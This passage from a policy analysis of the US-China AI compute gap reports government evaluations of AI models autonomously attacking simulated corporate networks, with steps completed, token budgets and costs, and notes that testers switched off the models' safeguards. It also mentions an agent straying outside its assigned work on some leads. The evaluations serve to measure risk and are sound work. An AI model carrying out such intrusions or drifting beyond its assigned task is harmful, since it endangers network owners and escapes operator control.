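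Simulations also don't have to finish within minutes. A country with a tenth of the chips can run the same job for ten weeks instead of one, or give its weapons laboratories a tenfold larger share of its chips. If it does neither, its engineers will simulate fewer versions before they have to settle on a design. They also have to check their results in wind tunnels and flight tests, which take the same time however many chips they have.

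### Returns to compute by type of use

The ratings in the table are judgements based on this evidence. They leave out cyber operations, where testers have directly measured the effect of extra compute.

| Use | Where the computation runs | What limits the benefit of more compute | Returns to compute | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance and target recognition | On the weapon | Camera detail, number of weapons, targets in view | Very low beyond one adequate processor per weapon | Moderate: experts on both sides agree about computer vision, but there are few figures for newer weapons |
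| Intelligence and sensor data | Secure data centres, with some work on ships and aircraft | New data from sensors, people to act on the results | High while a backlog remains, then low | Moderate: one official figure for Maven's language models, none for its imagery |
| Decision support | Data centres and command posts | Aircraft, munitions, human approval | Low for the number of proposals, unknown for their quality | Moderate: strike counts from one war, against a much weaker enemy |
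| Control of drone swarms | Mostly on the drones | Radio links, onboard processors, number of drones | Probably low in battle, possibly higher in training | Weak: no public figures |
| Simulation, wargaming and weapons design | Data centres, before a war | Wrong assumptions, physical tests | Moderate, with no clear ceiling | Weak: arithmetic only, no military measurements |

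## Cyber operations, where the effect of compute has been measured

Cyber operations are the military use of AI with the best public evidence on the effect of compute, because testers have given the same models different amounts of it and measured the results. Most of this evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. Success is also easy to judge, because the attacker either ends up in control of the network or doesn't.

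### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model works alone and may use up to 100 million tokens per run, counting everything it reads and writes.

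According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps of the simulated attack on average and never finished it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, on a network with industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed.

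AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later ran the same test on a Chinese model, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). All the models in the table had the same limit of 100 million tokens, so the differences come from the models, not the compute.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
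| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (US) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

The network had no human defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

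### What more compute adds to the same model

No model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. Three runs of 10 million tokens can't replace one run of 30 million, because each starts from the beginning. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve another 8 percent or so of AISI's shorter cyber tasks.

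AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each extra token helped less as the budget grew. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million. At that rate, ten times the tokens would add about 18 points, which would more than quadruple a 5 percent success rate but raise a 50 percent rate only to about 68 percent.

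AISI also estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long it would take a human expert. When AISI raised the token budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the limit for one recent model rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models, it rose from about two hours to about 14. These sixfold and sevenfold gains imply a returns exponent of 0.6 to 0.65, so ten times the compute would allow tasks about four times as long.

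Better models can also complete longer tasks. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete on a fixed budget had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the fourfold increase that comes from ten times the compute for each task would take a little over nine months. On this measure, that much extra compute is worth about as much as having models nine months ahead. The comparison is rough because AISI's set has only six tasks longer than eight hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also beat the February trend, and if models improve faster, the same extra compute is worth fewer months.

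Some models gained more from extra compute than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on The Last Ones. Three were still completing more steps as they approached 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped improving with only part of the attack completed, and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off close to completing it.

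AISI's hardest test suggests that a better model can matter more than any affordable increase in compute. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated network with stronger protection and no route that its designers deliberately left open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newest OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

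But the network still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

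These findings may not carry over to other military work. McFadyen and colleagues also gave models far more tokens than usual for a set of medical questions, and the scores barely changed. AISI thinks compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, which is seldom possible in planning or intelligence analysis.

### How far Chinese models trail on cyber tasks

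AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

Capability, rather than compute, seems to have limited GLM-5.2. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones, then stalled with plenty of tokens left. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skills for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

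AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether Chinese models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, released in July, had mixed results. It got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.6 had five months earlier, and completed it once. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, it never reached the most serious level, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached that level on an average of 20 of 41 flaws. If Chinese models were equally capable, as assumed here, cyber operations would therefore change more than the gap of a few months suggests.

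### What attacks and vulnerability searches cost

Even the longest runs are cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which did not get as far. On the harder Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, took 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429.

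Fewer figures exist for finding vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit and defenders try to fix. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws for $0.81 each. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49 per flaw, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive, cost $31.85.

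A full search would cost more than these figures. A Security left out the cost of finding leads and writing reports, and it tested the models inside its own product. Finding planted flaws in small applications is also easier than finding unknown ones in widely used software. DeepSeek's low cost wouldn't give China an advantage, since Americans can run the same open-weight model.

At the two dollars per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $168 would pay for roughly 84 hours on one chip. A run probably takes less time than that, because OpenAI's price includes its profit and other costs. At 84 hours per run, 10,000 chips could carry out about 2,900 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's every day, or more than a million a year. Those chips would be about 0.4 percent of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that China probably has.

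Some tasks will need many more tokens. AISI expects that tasks which take a person weeks will need billions of tokens. A billion tokens would cost about $2,300 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price, so the same 10,000 chips could finish about 200 such tasks a day.

### Many cheap attempts against layered defences

Organisations protect their networks with several layers, such as passwords, firewalls and software that looks for unusual behaviour, without expecting any one layer to hold every time. In testimony to Congress's China commission, Lohn argued that this approach fails against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learning where the holes are. He pointed to a Chinese attacker who had linked about 20 AI models to attack real organisations. The techniques were ordinary, but the models could try many of them.

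The testimony cites his own earlier research, which is more favourable to defenders. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, begins with attackers that try something different each time but learn nothing from failure. If each layer fails with probability *p*, and there are *n* layers and *N* attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is:

*L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ*

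If each of ten defensive layers fails 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a break-in. An attacker with ten times the compute could make fifty attempts and raise that chance to about 1 percent, but three more layers with the same failure rate would bring it back down to about 0.1 percent.

Learning matters far more than the number of attempts. In Lohn's second model, a layer stays beaten once an attacker has beaten it. To get through 15 layers that each fail one time in 20, an attacker that never learns would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts, while one that learns needs about 285. The defender's best chance is to notice the attacker during those 285 attempts, remove it and repair the damage.

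If the defender has a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt, Lohn calculates that there is less than a 5 percent chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers succeeds. By the same formula, a million attackers would have about a 36 percent chance of at least one success, so ten times the compute would help them a great deal. Three more layers of defense would cut that chance to about 2 percent. Raising the chance of noticing each attempt from 5 to 10 percent would make success almost impossible.

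Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might overhear them. But a single government running thousands of copies of an AI model could pass findings between them privately, so that a new copy could start where a detected one had stopped. The defender would then have to find and repair the broken layers before the next copy used them. This favours whichever side works faster, and more compute for monitoring could make the defender faster.

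His model also treats the layers as independent, although one stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past several of them. He offers the model as a way to think about scale, not as a forecast.

### Attack with equal models and ten times the compute

A tenfold lead in compute would add very little against a weakly defended network. The newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, so if runs were independent, three would give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. A country with ten times the compute could make 30 runs, but the extra runs would raise that chance by only about six percentage points.

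Extra compute would help more against networks that the model can only just break into. The country with more chips could use ten times as many tokens on every target and would get into some networks that the other could not. But a country with fewer chips could use just as many tokens on the targets it cared about most, since even a very long run uses a tiny fraction of its chips. A shortage would affect it only if it wanted to attack very many difficult targets at once.

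Few governments have that many targets worth attacking. If a military wanted to enter 5,000 foreign networks and used ten runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's on each (both numbers are invented), 10,000 chips could complete the 50,000 runs in about 18 days, and 100,000 chips could complete them in less than two. The difference could matter at the start of a war, but a country that expected a war could begin earlier, and attackers often move slowly to avoid detection.

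The need for people also limits the number of attacks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations, and their paper's title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, suggests that skilled hackers are becoming less of a bottleneck. A military still needs people to choose targets, judge what stolen data is worth and decide when to disable a system. It also needs to keep agents on task. In A Security's test, DeepSeek's model strayed outside its assigned work on at least 4.5 percent of leads, and a military agent that strayed might expose an operation or damage a neutral country's network.

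China's gains from AI in cyber operations so far are uncertain. In April Lohn described the threat as "more hypothetical than realized". Since then The Jakarta Post has reported AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, without identifying the attackers.

### Defence, and the slow installation of patches

Defence could use more compute than attack, because a defender has to protect every network that matters while an attacker can choose its targets. Testing a million organisations once a month with runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's, at 84 chip-hours each, would take about 115,000 chips working constantly, or roughly 0.4 percent of the American stock and 4 percent of China's. Watching those networks for attackers around the clock would take more chips. The American lead would therefore make nationwide defence easier to provide, if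 organisations used it.

Repair would probably hold them back first. AI can help write patches, which are software changes that remove flaws, but Lohn told the commission that the hard part is installing them on real systems. Some systems can't easily be shut down or restarted, and patches occasionally crash computers, so organisations often wait. AI already finds more flaws than some software maintainers can handle, and a few have stopped paying outsiders to report them. Anthropic had not released its full list of flaws because it too was overwhelmed.

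Incomplete patching limits the defensive value of a compute lead. In an invented example, a widely used program has 100 flaws that AI could find. China finds 20 of them. The United States, with more compute, finds 60, including 12 of China's 20. If every American computer received patches for all 60, China would have eight flaws left to use. If only half the computers had the patches, American computers would be open to an average of 14 of China's 20.

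If the United States used even more compute and found all 100 flaws, but patches were still on only half the computers, the average would fall to ten. Installing patches for the original 60 flaws on every computer would lower it more. In practice, both countries would probably find many of the same easy flaws, so more than 12 would overlap, but unpatched computers would still be exposed.

Finding more flaws could even help attackers. Once a software company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, then attack computers that haven't installed it. AI shortens the time this takes. Lohn warned that an American lead in finding flaws, and even in developing patches, could inadvertently give adversaries a "deluge of intrusion tools". Withholding the patches would avoid this but leave the flaws open to anyone who found them independently, which China would be more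 likely to do if its models were equally capable.

AI could also speed up the repair work. Lohn suggests using it to help organisations install patches and fix simple mistakes such as default passwords and unencrypted data, which have caused most major break-ins. Checking for such mistakes takes little compute. It mainly requires access to the network and someone with authority to change it, and buying more chips provides neither.

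## How much compute the Chinese military needs and whether it can claim it first

The PLA publishes many of its requests for AI systems because it wants bids from commercial companies that have never worked for it. These tenders are the best public evidence of what it wants to do with AI and which chips it wants to use. They provide a good deal of information about the size of individual projects but much less about the PLA's total demand for compute.

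### What the PLA asks for

In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024. They found requests for programs that recognise ships in satellite images, pick out submarines in sonar recordings, translate foreign broadcasts and propose actions to commanders. One tender sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another sought one to make deepfakes from video, audio and text collected in at least ten languages.

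Most of the projects are small, with modest budgets and deadlines often only three to six months away, so the researchers think the PLA is building prototypes to find out what works. None of the tenders was for a major weapon. The projects also need very different amounts of compute. A laptop could assign 80 aircraft to their targets, while a translation system needs more chips for each additional channel it monitors.

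*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) examines tenders up to 2026 and finds that the PLA often asks for commercial models by name, including those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit sought a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another tender was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for attack and defence, that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack".

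The PLA also seeks American chips. In May 2025 a research laboratory requested sixteen banned Nvidia H100s to model the electromagnetic and infrared characteristics of objects. It planned to use two fairly small models, DeepSeek-70B and Alibaba's Qwen-32B. At one byte per parameter, the larger model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. Sixteen chips, or two ordinary servers, would be plenty to run both models, and the laboratory may have wanted the spare chips to adapt them to its own data. Another tender, two months later, was for a server with H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which could help with modelling weapons.

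The largest request that McFaul and Bresnick describe came in July 2024, when a PLA unit sought to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. A core-hour is one processor core working for one hour, so 10 million would keep about 18 servers with 64 cores each busy for a year.

WireScreen, which collects Chinese business records, has counted requests over a longer period, from 2019 to 2025. Military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times in those years, and nearly half of the requests were for the A100 or the A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (2026). The requests came from "nearly every branch" of the armed forces, including units that simulate nuclear explosions, run war games or carry out cyberattacks, according to a *New York Times* report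 relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 of WireScreen's procurement records to trace 374 companies and institutions involved in the trade.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the commission concluded that China was trying to evade export controls to get chips for "intelligentisation", the PLA's word for building AI into its weapons, command and logistics, and that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed American ones. *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s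 most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commission also called China's compute gap "substantial" and attributed it largely to export controls. The Taiwanese news article *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) adds that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently bought H200s and rented computing power.

The commission's finding adds less to the evidence than its official standing suggests because, according to SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, its report relies on CSET's April review of tenders. Most of the recent press coverage is based on CSET's collection or WireScreen's, and both consist of notices that Chinese public bodies chose to publish. A substantial national gap in compute also doesn't show that the PLA is short of chips.

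### What tenders cannot show

A tender shows that a buyer wanted chips. Even a record of the winning bidder doesn't show that the chips arrived, as The Wire China cautions in a July 2026 investigation of Nvidia's Chinese partners. Some bidders also falsify their papers. In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT firm, for a year for doing so, and QOSHE's *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes the offence as common.

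The tenders also don't show how much American hardware the PLA uses. McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess this from their documents, many of which require domestic technology. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by military task because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks.

Secret purchases are the most serious gap. If the PLA were building a data centre with 50,000 chips for its cyber forces, it would have little reason to advertise the project to small commercial suppliers. American officials may know more than they have published. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) released a joint report in November with one annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force and another that is classified.

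Failed deliveries mean that the PLA received fewer chips than it publicly requested, but secrecy means that it probably requested more than appears in the public record. Secrecy matters more here because the largest military systems are the most likely to be missing from that record. The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants advanced chips, but its total needs have to be estimated from the tasks it would use them for.

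### Why controls on military buyers leak

End-user controls forbid sales to particular buyers, such as a military unit or a university on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US companies may not supply without a licence. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partner companies with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations on the list, including five of the "Seven Sons of National Defense" (seven universities with close military ties), subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and a PLA unit.

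Some buyers asked in their tenders for Nvidia chips or matching specifications, but the records don't show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that members do not necessarily receive products from it. Resellers further down the supply chain can sell the chips without Nvidia knowing, and Bresnick found no indication that American companies were supplying the PLA themselves.

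Suppliers hide the chips in several ways. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, looked at purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026 and found restricted Nvidia chips inside large orders covering many products and vendors. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled these orders. Costello reports that military buyers increasingly used shell companies and firms that rent out computing, and that in some records American chips were disguised inside "domestic" servers.

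US officials could not easily close these routes by checking more buyers. Once a chip is in China, its owner can move it or let somebody else use it without the exporter's knowledge, and IAPS points out that American exporters can't make Chinese cloud companies check who their customers are. Even a seller who knew every customer could not see what they computed. The PLA also buys finished AI systems from universities and companies that bought the chips legitimately. In an earlier study of military contracts from 2020, CSET concluded that controls on particular buyers would probably not be enough and suggested restricting chips by their technical characteristics, as the October 2022 rules later did.

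The small size of the orders explains much of the leakage. A smuggler can deliver sixteen chips in two servers. Investigators are much more likely to notice the tens of thousands of chips that a commercial laboratory would need for a large training run.

### Nvidia's claim that China has enough

Nvidia says the PLA has no shortage of chips. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China now has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had earlier said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China doesn't need them to build its military, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake, but its claims still need to be checked against the numbers. According to Stan, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include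 the H200, in China in the third quarter of 2026, before it stopped shipping them.

Huang is partly right about security, since Beijing does distrust American chips. In November 2025 it ordered every state-funded data centre to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. But the tenders show that military units kept asking for Nvidia hardware after years of warnings about dependence on it.

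"Millions" is plausible as a count of chips. Huawei's output for 2025 and 2026 alone is about 2.3 million, though about half of this year's chips lack high-bandwidth memory. Measured by processing power, China's whole stock, including American chips, is about 2.7 million H100-equivalents.

The known military requests are tiny compared with that stock, even though the table overstates them by counting every chip as an H100. Many of the requests were for older, slower chips.

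| Request | Chips | Share of 2.7 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen H100s for one laboratory | 16 | 0.0006% |
| 10 million core-hours, if each were an hour on a whole AI chip | about 1,140 for a year | 0.04% |
| All 540 requests in WireScreen's count, at 16 chips each | about 8,600 | 0.3% |
| The same 540 requests, at 100 chips each | 54,000 | 2% |

The assumption of 100 chips per request is generous. The average contract that military-linked buyers awarded to Nvidia's partners was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000. That would buy about 20 H20s at the price Chinese companies were paying in early 2025, if the contract covered nothing else. By contrast, Maginfra, another Nvidia partner, signed a deal worth 1.1 billion yuan with an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank, about 650 times the average military contract.

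The PLA could have hidden much larger purchases, so a better test is to estimate how many chips it might need. Giving each of its roughly two million service members an AI agent working around the clock would take about 140,000 of Huawei's newest chips, at 14 agents per chip. Attempting more than a million network break-ins a year would take another 10,000 chips, and testing the defences of a million Chinese organisations every month would take 115,000. Running video from 10,000 drones through a general-purpose model, frame by frame, would take 33,000. The total is about 300,000 chips, or 11 percent of China's stock.

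This list goes far beyond anything the PLA has publicly asked for. Few soldiers could use an agent at all hours, and specialised vision models would do the video work with far fewer chips. But the agents need chips with high-bandwidth memory, and 140,000 would be nearly a fifth of those Huawei will make this year. Nvidia is therefore probably right about today's needs, though it goes too far in claiming this for "every" military use.

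Even if China has chips to spare, the PLA still seeks out Nvidia's, most likely because they are easier to use. A laboratory whose programs run on CUDA, Nvidia's software, would have to rewrite them for Huawei's chips, and the V100 and A100 also handle the 64-bit numbers that physics simulations need. A researcher with a six-month deadline may prefer two smuggled servers to months of adapting software. This preference doesn't mean the PLA is short of chips, but it does mean the controls can hinder its work. A unit might wait longer, pay more or make do with older hardware. Costello found that the controls caused "friction and shortages" without stopping military access.

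### How priority can cancel a tenfold gap

The amount of compute that a military has depends on how much its country has and how the country divides it:

*military compute = national stock × share given to the military*

If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, the United States would have about 32 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and China about 3.2 million. If the American armed forces got 1 percent of their country's stock and the PLA got 10 percent of China's, each would have about 320,000, despite the tenfold national gap. The generous list above would require only about that many chips.

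China's government is well placed to set aside a share of computing power for the military. RAND (2026) describes the PLA's adoption of AI as a "leader-level priority". Beijing has told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese makers, and has reportedly told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, according to Bresnick. A government that can tell private companies which chips to use could also tell them to reserve computing power for the military.

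China needs a share equal to the American share multiplied by the compute gap. The table shows this share for the range of gaps plausible in late 2026.

| US military's share of American compute | China's share to match it, 6-to-1 gap | 10-to-1 gap | 12-to-1 gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6% | 10% | 12% |
| 3% | 18% | 30% | 36% |
| 5% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 60% | 100% | impossible |

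Giving its military first claim on chips can offset China's disadvantage only while the US military uses a small share of American chips. With a 10-to-1 gap, the United States could match every AI chip in China by giving its armed forces a tenth of its own. An American government at war might do that if the military had enough work for 3 million chips. The 1 percent share in the example is an assumption, though officials' complaints about secure computing suggest that the real share is low.

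The PLA also doesn't need to match American forces' compute exactly. If the US had 10 times as much compute as China, and China gave its military 5 percent while the US gave its own 1 percent, American forces would have twice as much compute as the PLA. With a returns exponent of 0.5, they would get about 1.4 times as much useful output, and with an exponent of 0.25, about 1.2 times. For many tasks, differences of that size would matter less than who had better sensors or more missiles.

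### What China would give up

Giving chips to the PLA leaves fewer for other users. McFaul and Bresnick note that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models, so taking chips from those laboratories would slow development of the models that the PLA itself buys.

The stock of AI chips inside China should grow from about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to between 2.7 and 3.2 million a year later, depending on smuggling. If the PLA took 10 percent, civilian users would need roughly two and a half to three and a half months to get back to the computing power they had before. They would stay that far behind where they would otherwise be for as long as the PLA kept its share. The American stock is likely to double in the same year. The US military would get the same number of chips by taking 1 percent of it, which would set American civilian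 users back by about five days.

That delay is an average, and Beijing could choose which companies to delay. If leading AI developers had a third of the country's chips and lost the whole 10 percent, they would lose 30 percent of their compute and need about eight to twelve months to recover. If the government instead took the chips from companies that use them to recommend videos and products, China's best models might not be delayed at all. An intermediate option is for AI developers to turn customers away and keep training. Zhipu, for example, has limited sign-ups for its coding service.

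Chinese developers say they have little computing power to spare. In December 2026, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and mainly blamed limited computing power, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. In the same speech, he said M4 was 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier because of a redesign. Both claims come from the company through a state newspaper, and Yan had a product to explain and promote. But they suggest that a shortage may push developers to use computing power more efficiently. The PLA would benefit too, because it runs the same models.

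How much China would lose by moving chips to its military also depends on how it matched American models. If it trained its own, the move would leave less compute for the training that kept it level with the United States. If it had stolen American model weights, it could move many more chips without falling behind, at least until the next American model came out.

Giving the PLA a small share of China's chips would therefore delay civilian users only slightly, but giving it half would set them back by between sixteen months and two years. Beijing might accept that delay in a war but would be unlikely to accept it in peacetime to speed up administrative work.

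### Moving civilian chips to military work

Giving the PLA a tenth of China's chips would take time. The chips are spread across many companies' data centres, where their owners use them for other things. Civilian data centres also aren't safe for military secrets, because their operators can usually get into the machines and their networks connect to the internet. The PLA would have to isolate part of each site, screen the staff and bring in its data, or else move the servers to its own buildings, which would need enough power and cooling.

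China has done some of the preparation. It is building a National Integrated Computing Network to pool capacity in public and private data centres, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Some PLA units already rent computing from outside suppliers, so they have contracts and procedures they could expand. Software is also less of an obstacle to running popular models than it used to be. Chi and Xu report that Huawei contributed code that lets vLLM, the widely used program for running language models, work with different makers' chips.

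Chips can be wasted when the state decides who gets them. *Full Stack* criticises Chinese industrial policy for allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently. If an official took 20,000 Nvidia chips from a laboratory that needed them and sent them to a military headquarters whose software ran on Huawei chips, they would sit idle.

Dividing the chips among many secure sites would also waste some of their capacity. Most of the chip tenders that CSET reviewed were for equipment on the buyer's own premises. If 1,000 headquarters each ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a closed network of 32 Huawei chips, they would use 32,000 chips, only about 1 percent of China's stock. Most of that capacity would stand idle on an ordinary day, and the PLA couldn't easily lend it to a busier headquarters if the networks were closed to one another.

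These delays matter little for planned work, which can start months ahead. Mobilisation time matters most in a crisis that Beijing didn't expect, when the PLA would have only the chips it already controlled. Keeping a reserve would shorten the wait, but China couldn't use those chips for civilian work in the meantime.

### Uses that would make the shortage bind

A shortage would restrain the PLA if it needed more compute than Beijing was willing to give it. Agents are the most likely cause, because they call a model far more often than people asking questions do. Zheng Weimin, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has described the industry as moving from a factory for training models to a factory for producing tokens, according to Al Jazeera's *من الرقائق إلى الوكلاء الأذكياء.. الصين تبني نظاما موازيا للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

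If each service member had ten agents instead of one, the earlier estimate of 140,000 chips would rise to 1.4 million, or about half of China's stock. The United States would need a similarly large number of agents for its own forces, but it could run them on a few percent of its chips. Ten agents per service member seems implausible today, but it would be less so if agents could do the work of intelligence analysts, programmers and logistics planners with little supervision, because a headquarters could then add agents without adding staff to check them.

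Video analysis could become another large use of compute. The estimate of 33,000 chips covered 10,000 drones. If the PLA wanted a general-purpose model to examine every frame from 100,000 drones and cameras, it would need about 330,000 chips, more than everything on the generous list combined. Smaller vision models could still find vehicles, so with too few chips the PLA would lose only some accuracy or the ability to ask new questions about old footage.

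Demand for compute could be very high for a short time at the start of a war. To finish 5,000 cyber tasks of a billion tokens each on the first day, the PLA would need about 250,000 chips, in addition to those its analysts, drones and network defenders needed at the same time. Gaining access to enemy networks before the war would lower this peak, but the PLA would lose some of that access as defenders found intruders and changed their systems. The side with more chips could regain lost access faster.

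Military research could use any number of chips if AI agents became able to design weapons or improve AI models with little human help. If China then used 10 percent of its chips for that research, leaving less for the rest of its economy, the United States could match it with 1 percent of its own. Heim's factory analogy fits this case much better than it fits the requests in the tenders, which are mostly for translation, target recognition and small experiments.

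## What else limits the military use of AI in both countries

The United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, but private companies own most of it. American forces can use a chip only if it is connected to a network that holds their data, someone has paid for the time, and the model's developer allows the use. The Pentagon had trouble with all three conditions in 2026. The PLA also has problems that more chips wouldn't solve.

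### Rented models and classified networks

The Pentagon mostly rents its AI. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns even the taxpayer-funded Maven Smart System and licenses it to the armed forces. They think this leaves the military with little control over tools that shape life-and-death decisions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, sees renting as a strength. In May, he told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that private companies had spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and argued that his office should take advantage of that investment instead of trying to outspend the companies.

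Classified networks are separate from the internet, so a soldier can't paste a secret document into the public version of ChatGPT. A company has to install a copy of its model on servers inside the network, and an official has to sign an "authority to operate", which certifies that the system is secure enough. The Pentagon now wants to integrate new commercial models within thirty days of their release, but it has been slower than that even on unclassified systems. In mid-June, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, in July (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In mid-September, Vincent (2026) wrote in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the service's newest models had only recently come online.

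The Iran war strained the small pool of servers on secure networks. Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens in one day, 45 times the earlier peak, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Some later reports misreported this peak as a daily average. Stanley said his biggest fear was no longer the adversary but "can we keep up?"

By commercial standards, 20 billion tokens is not much. At the rate of DeepSeek's public service, about 47 chips could process them in a day, or about 125 if the models wrote every token instead of mostly reading. Even with fifty times as many to allow for larger models and uneven demand, the total would be a few thousand chips, in a country with the equivalent of about 32 million H100s. The estimate leaves out Maven's image analysis, for which no figures are public. Still, Stanley was probably short of secure capacity, not American chips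 in general.

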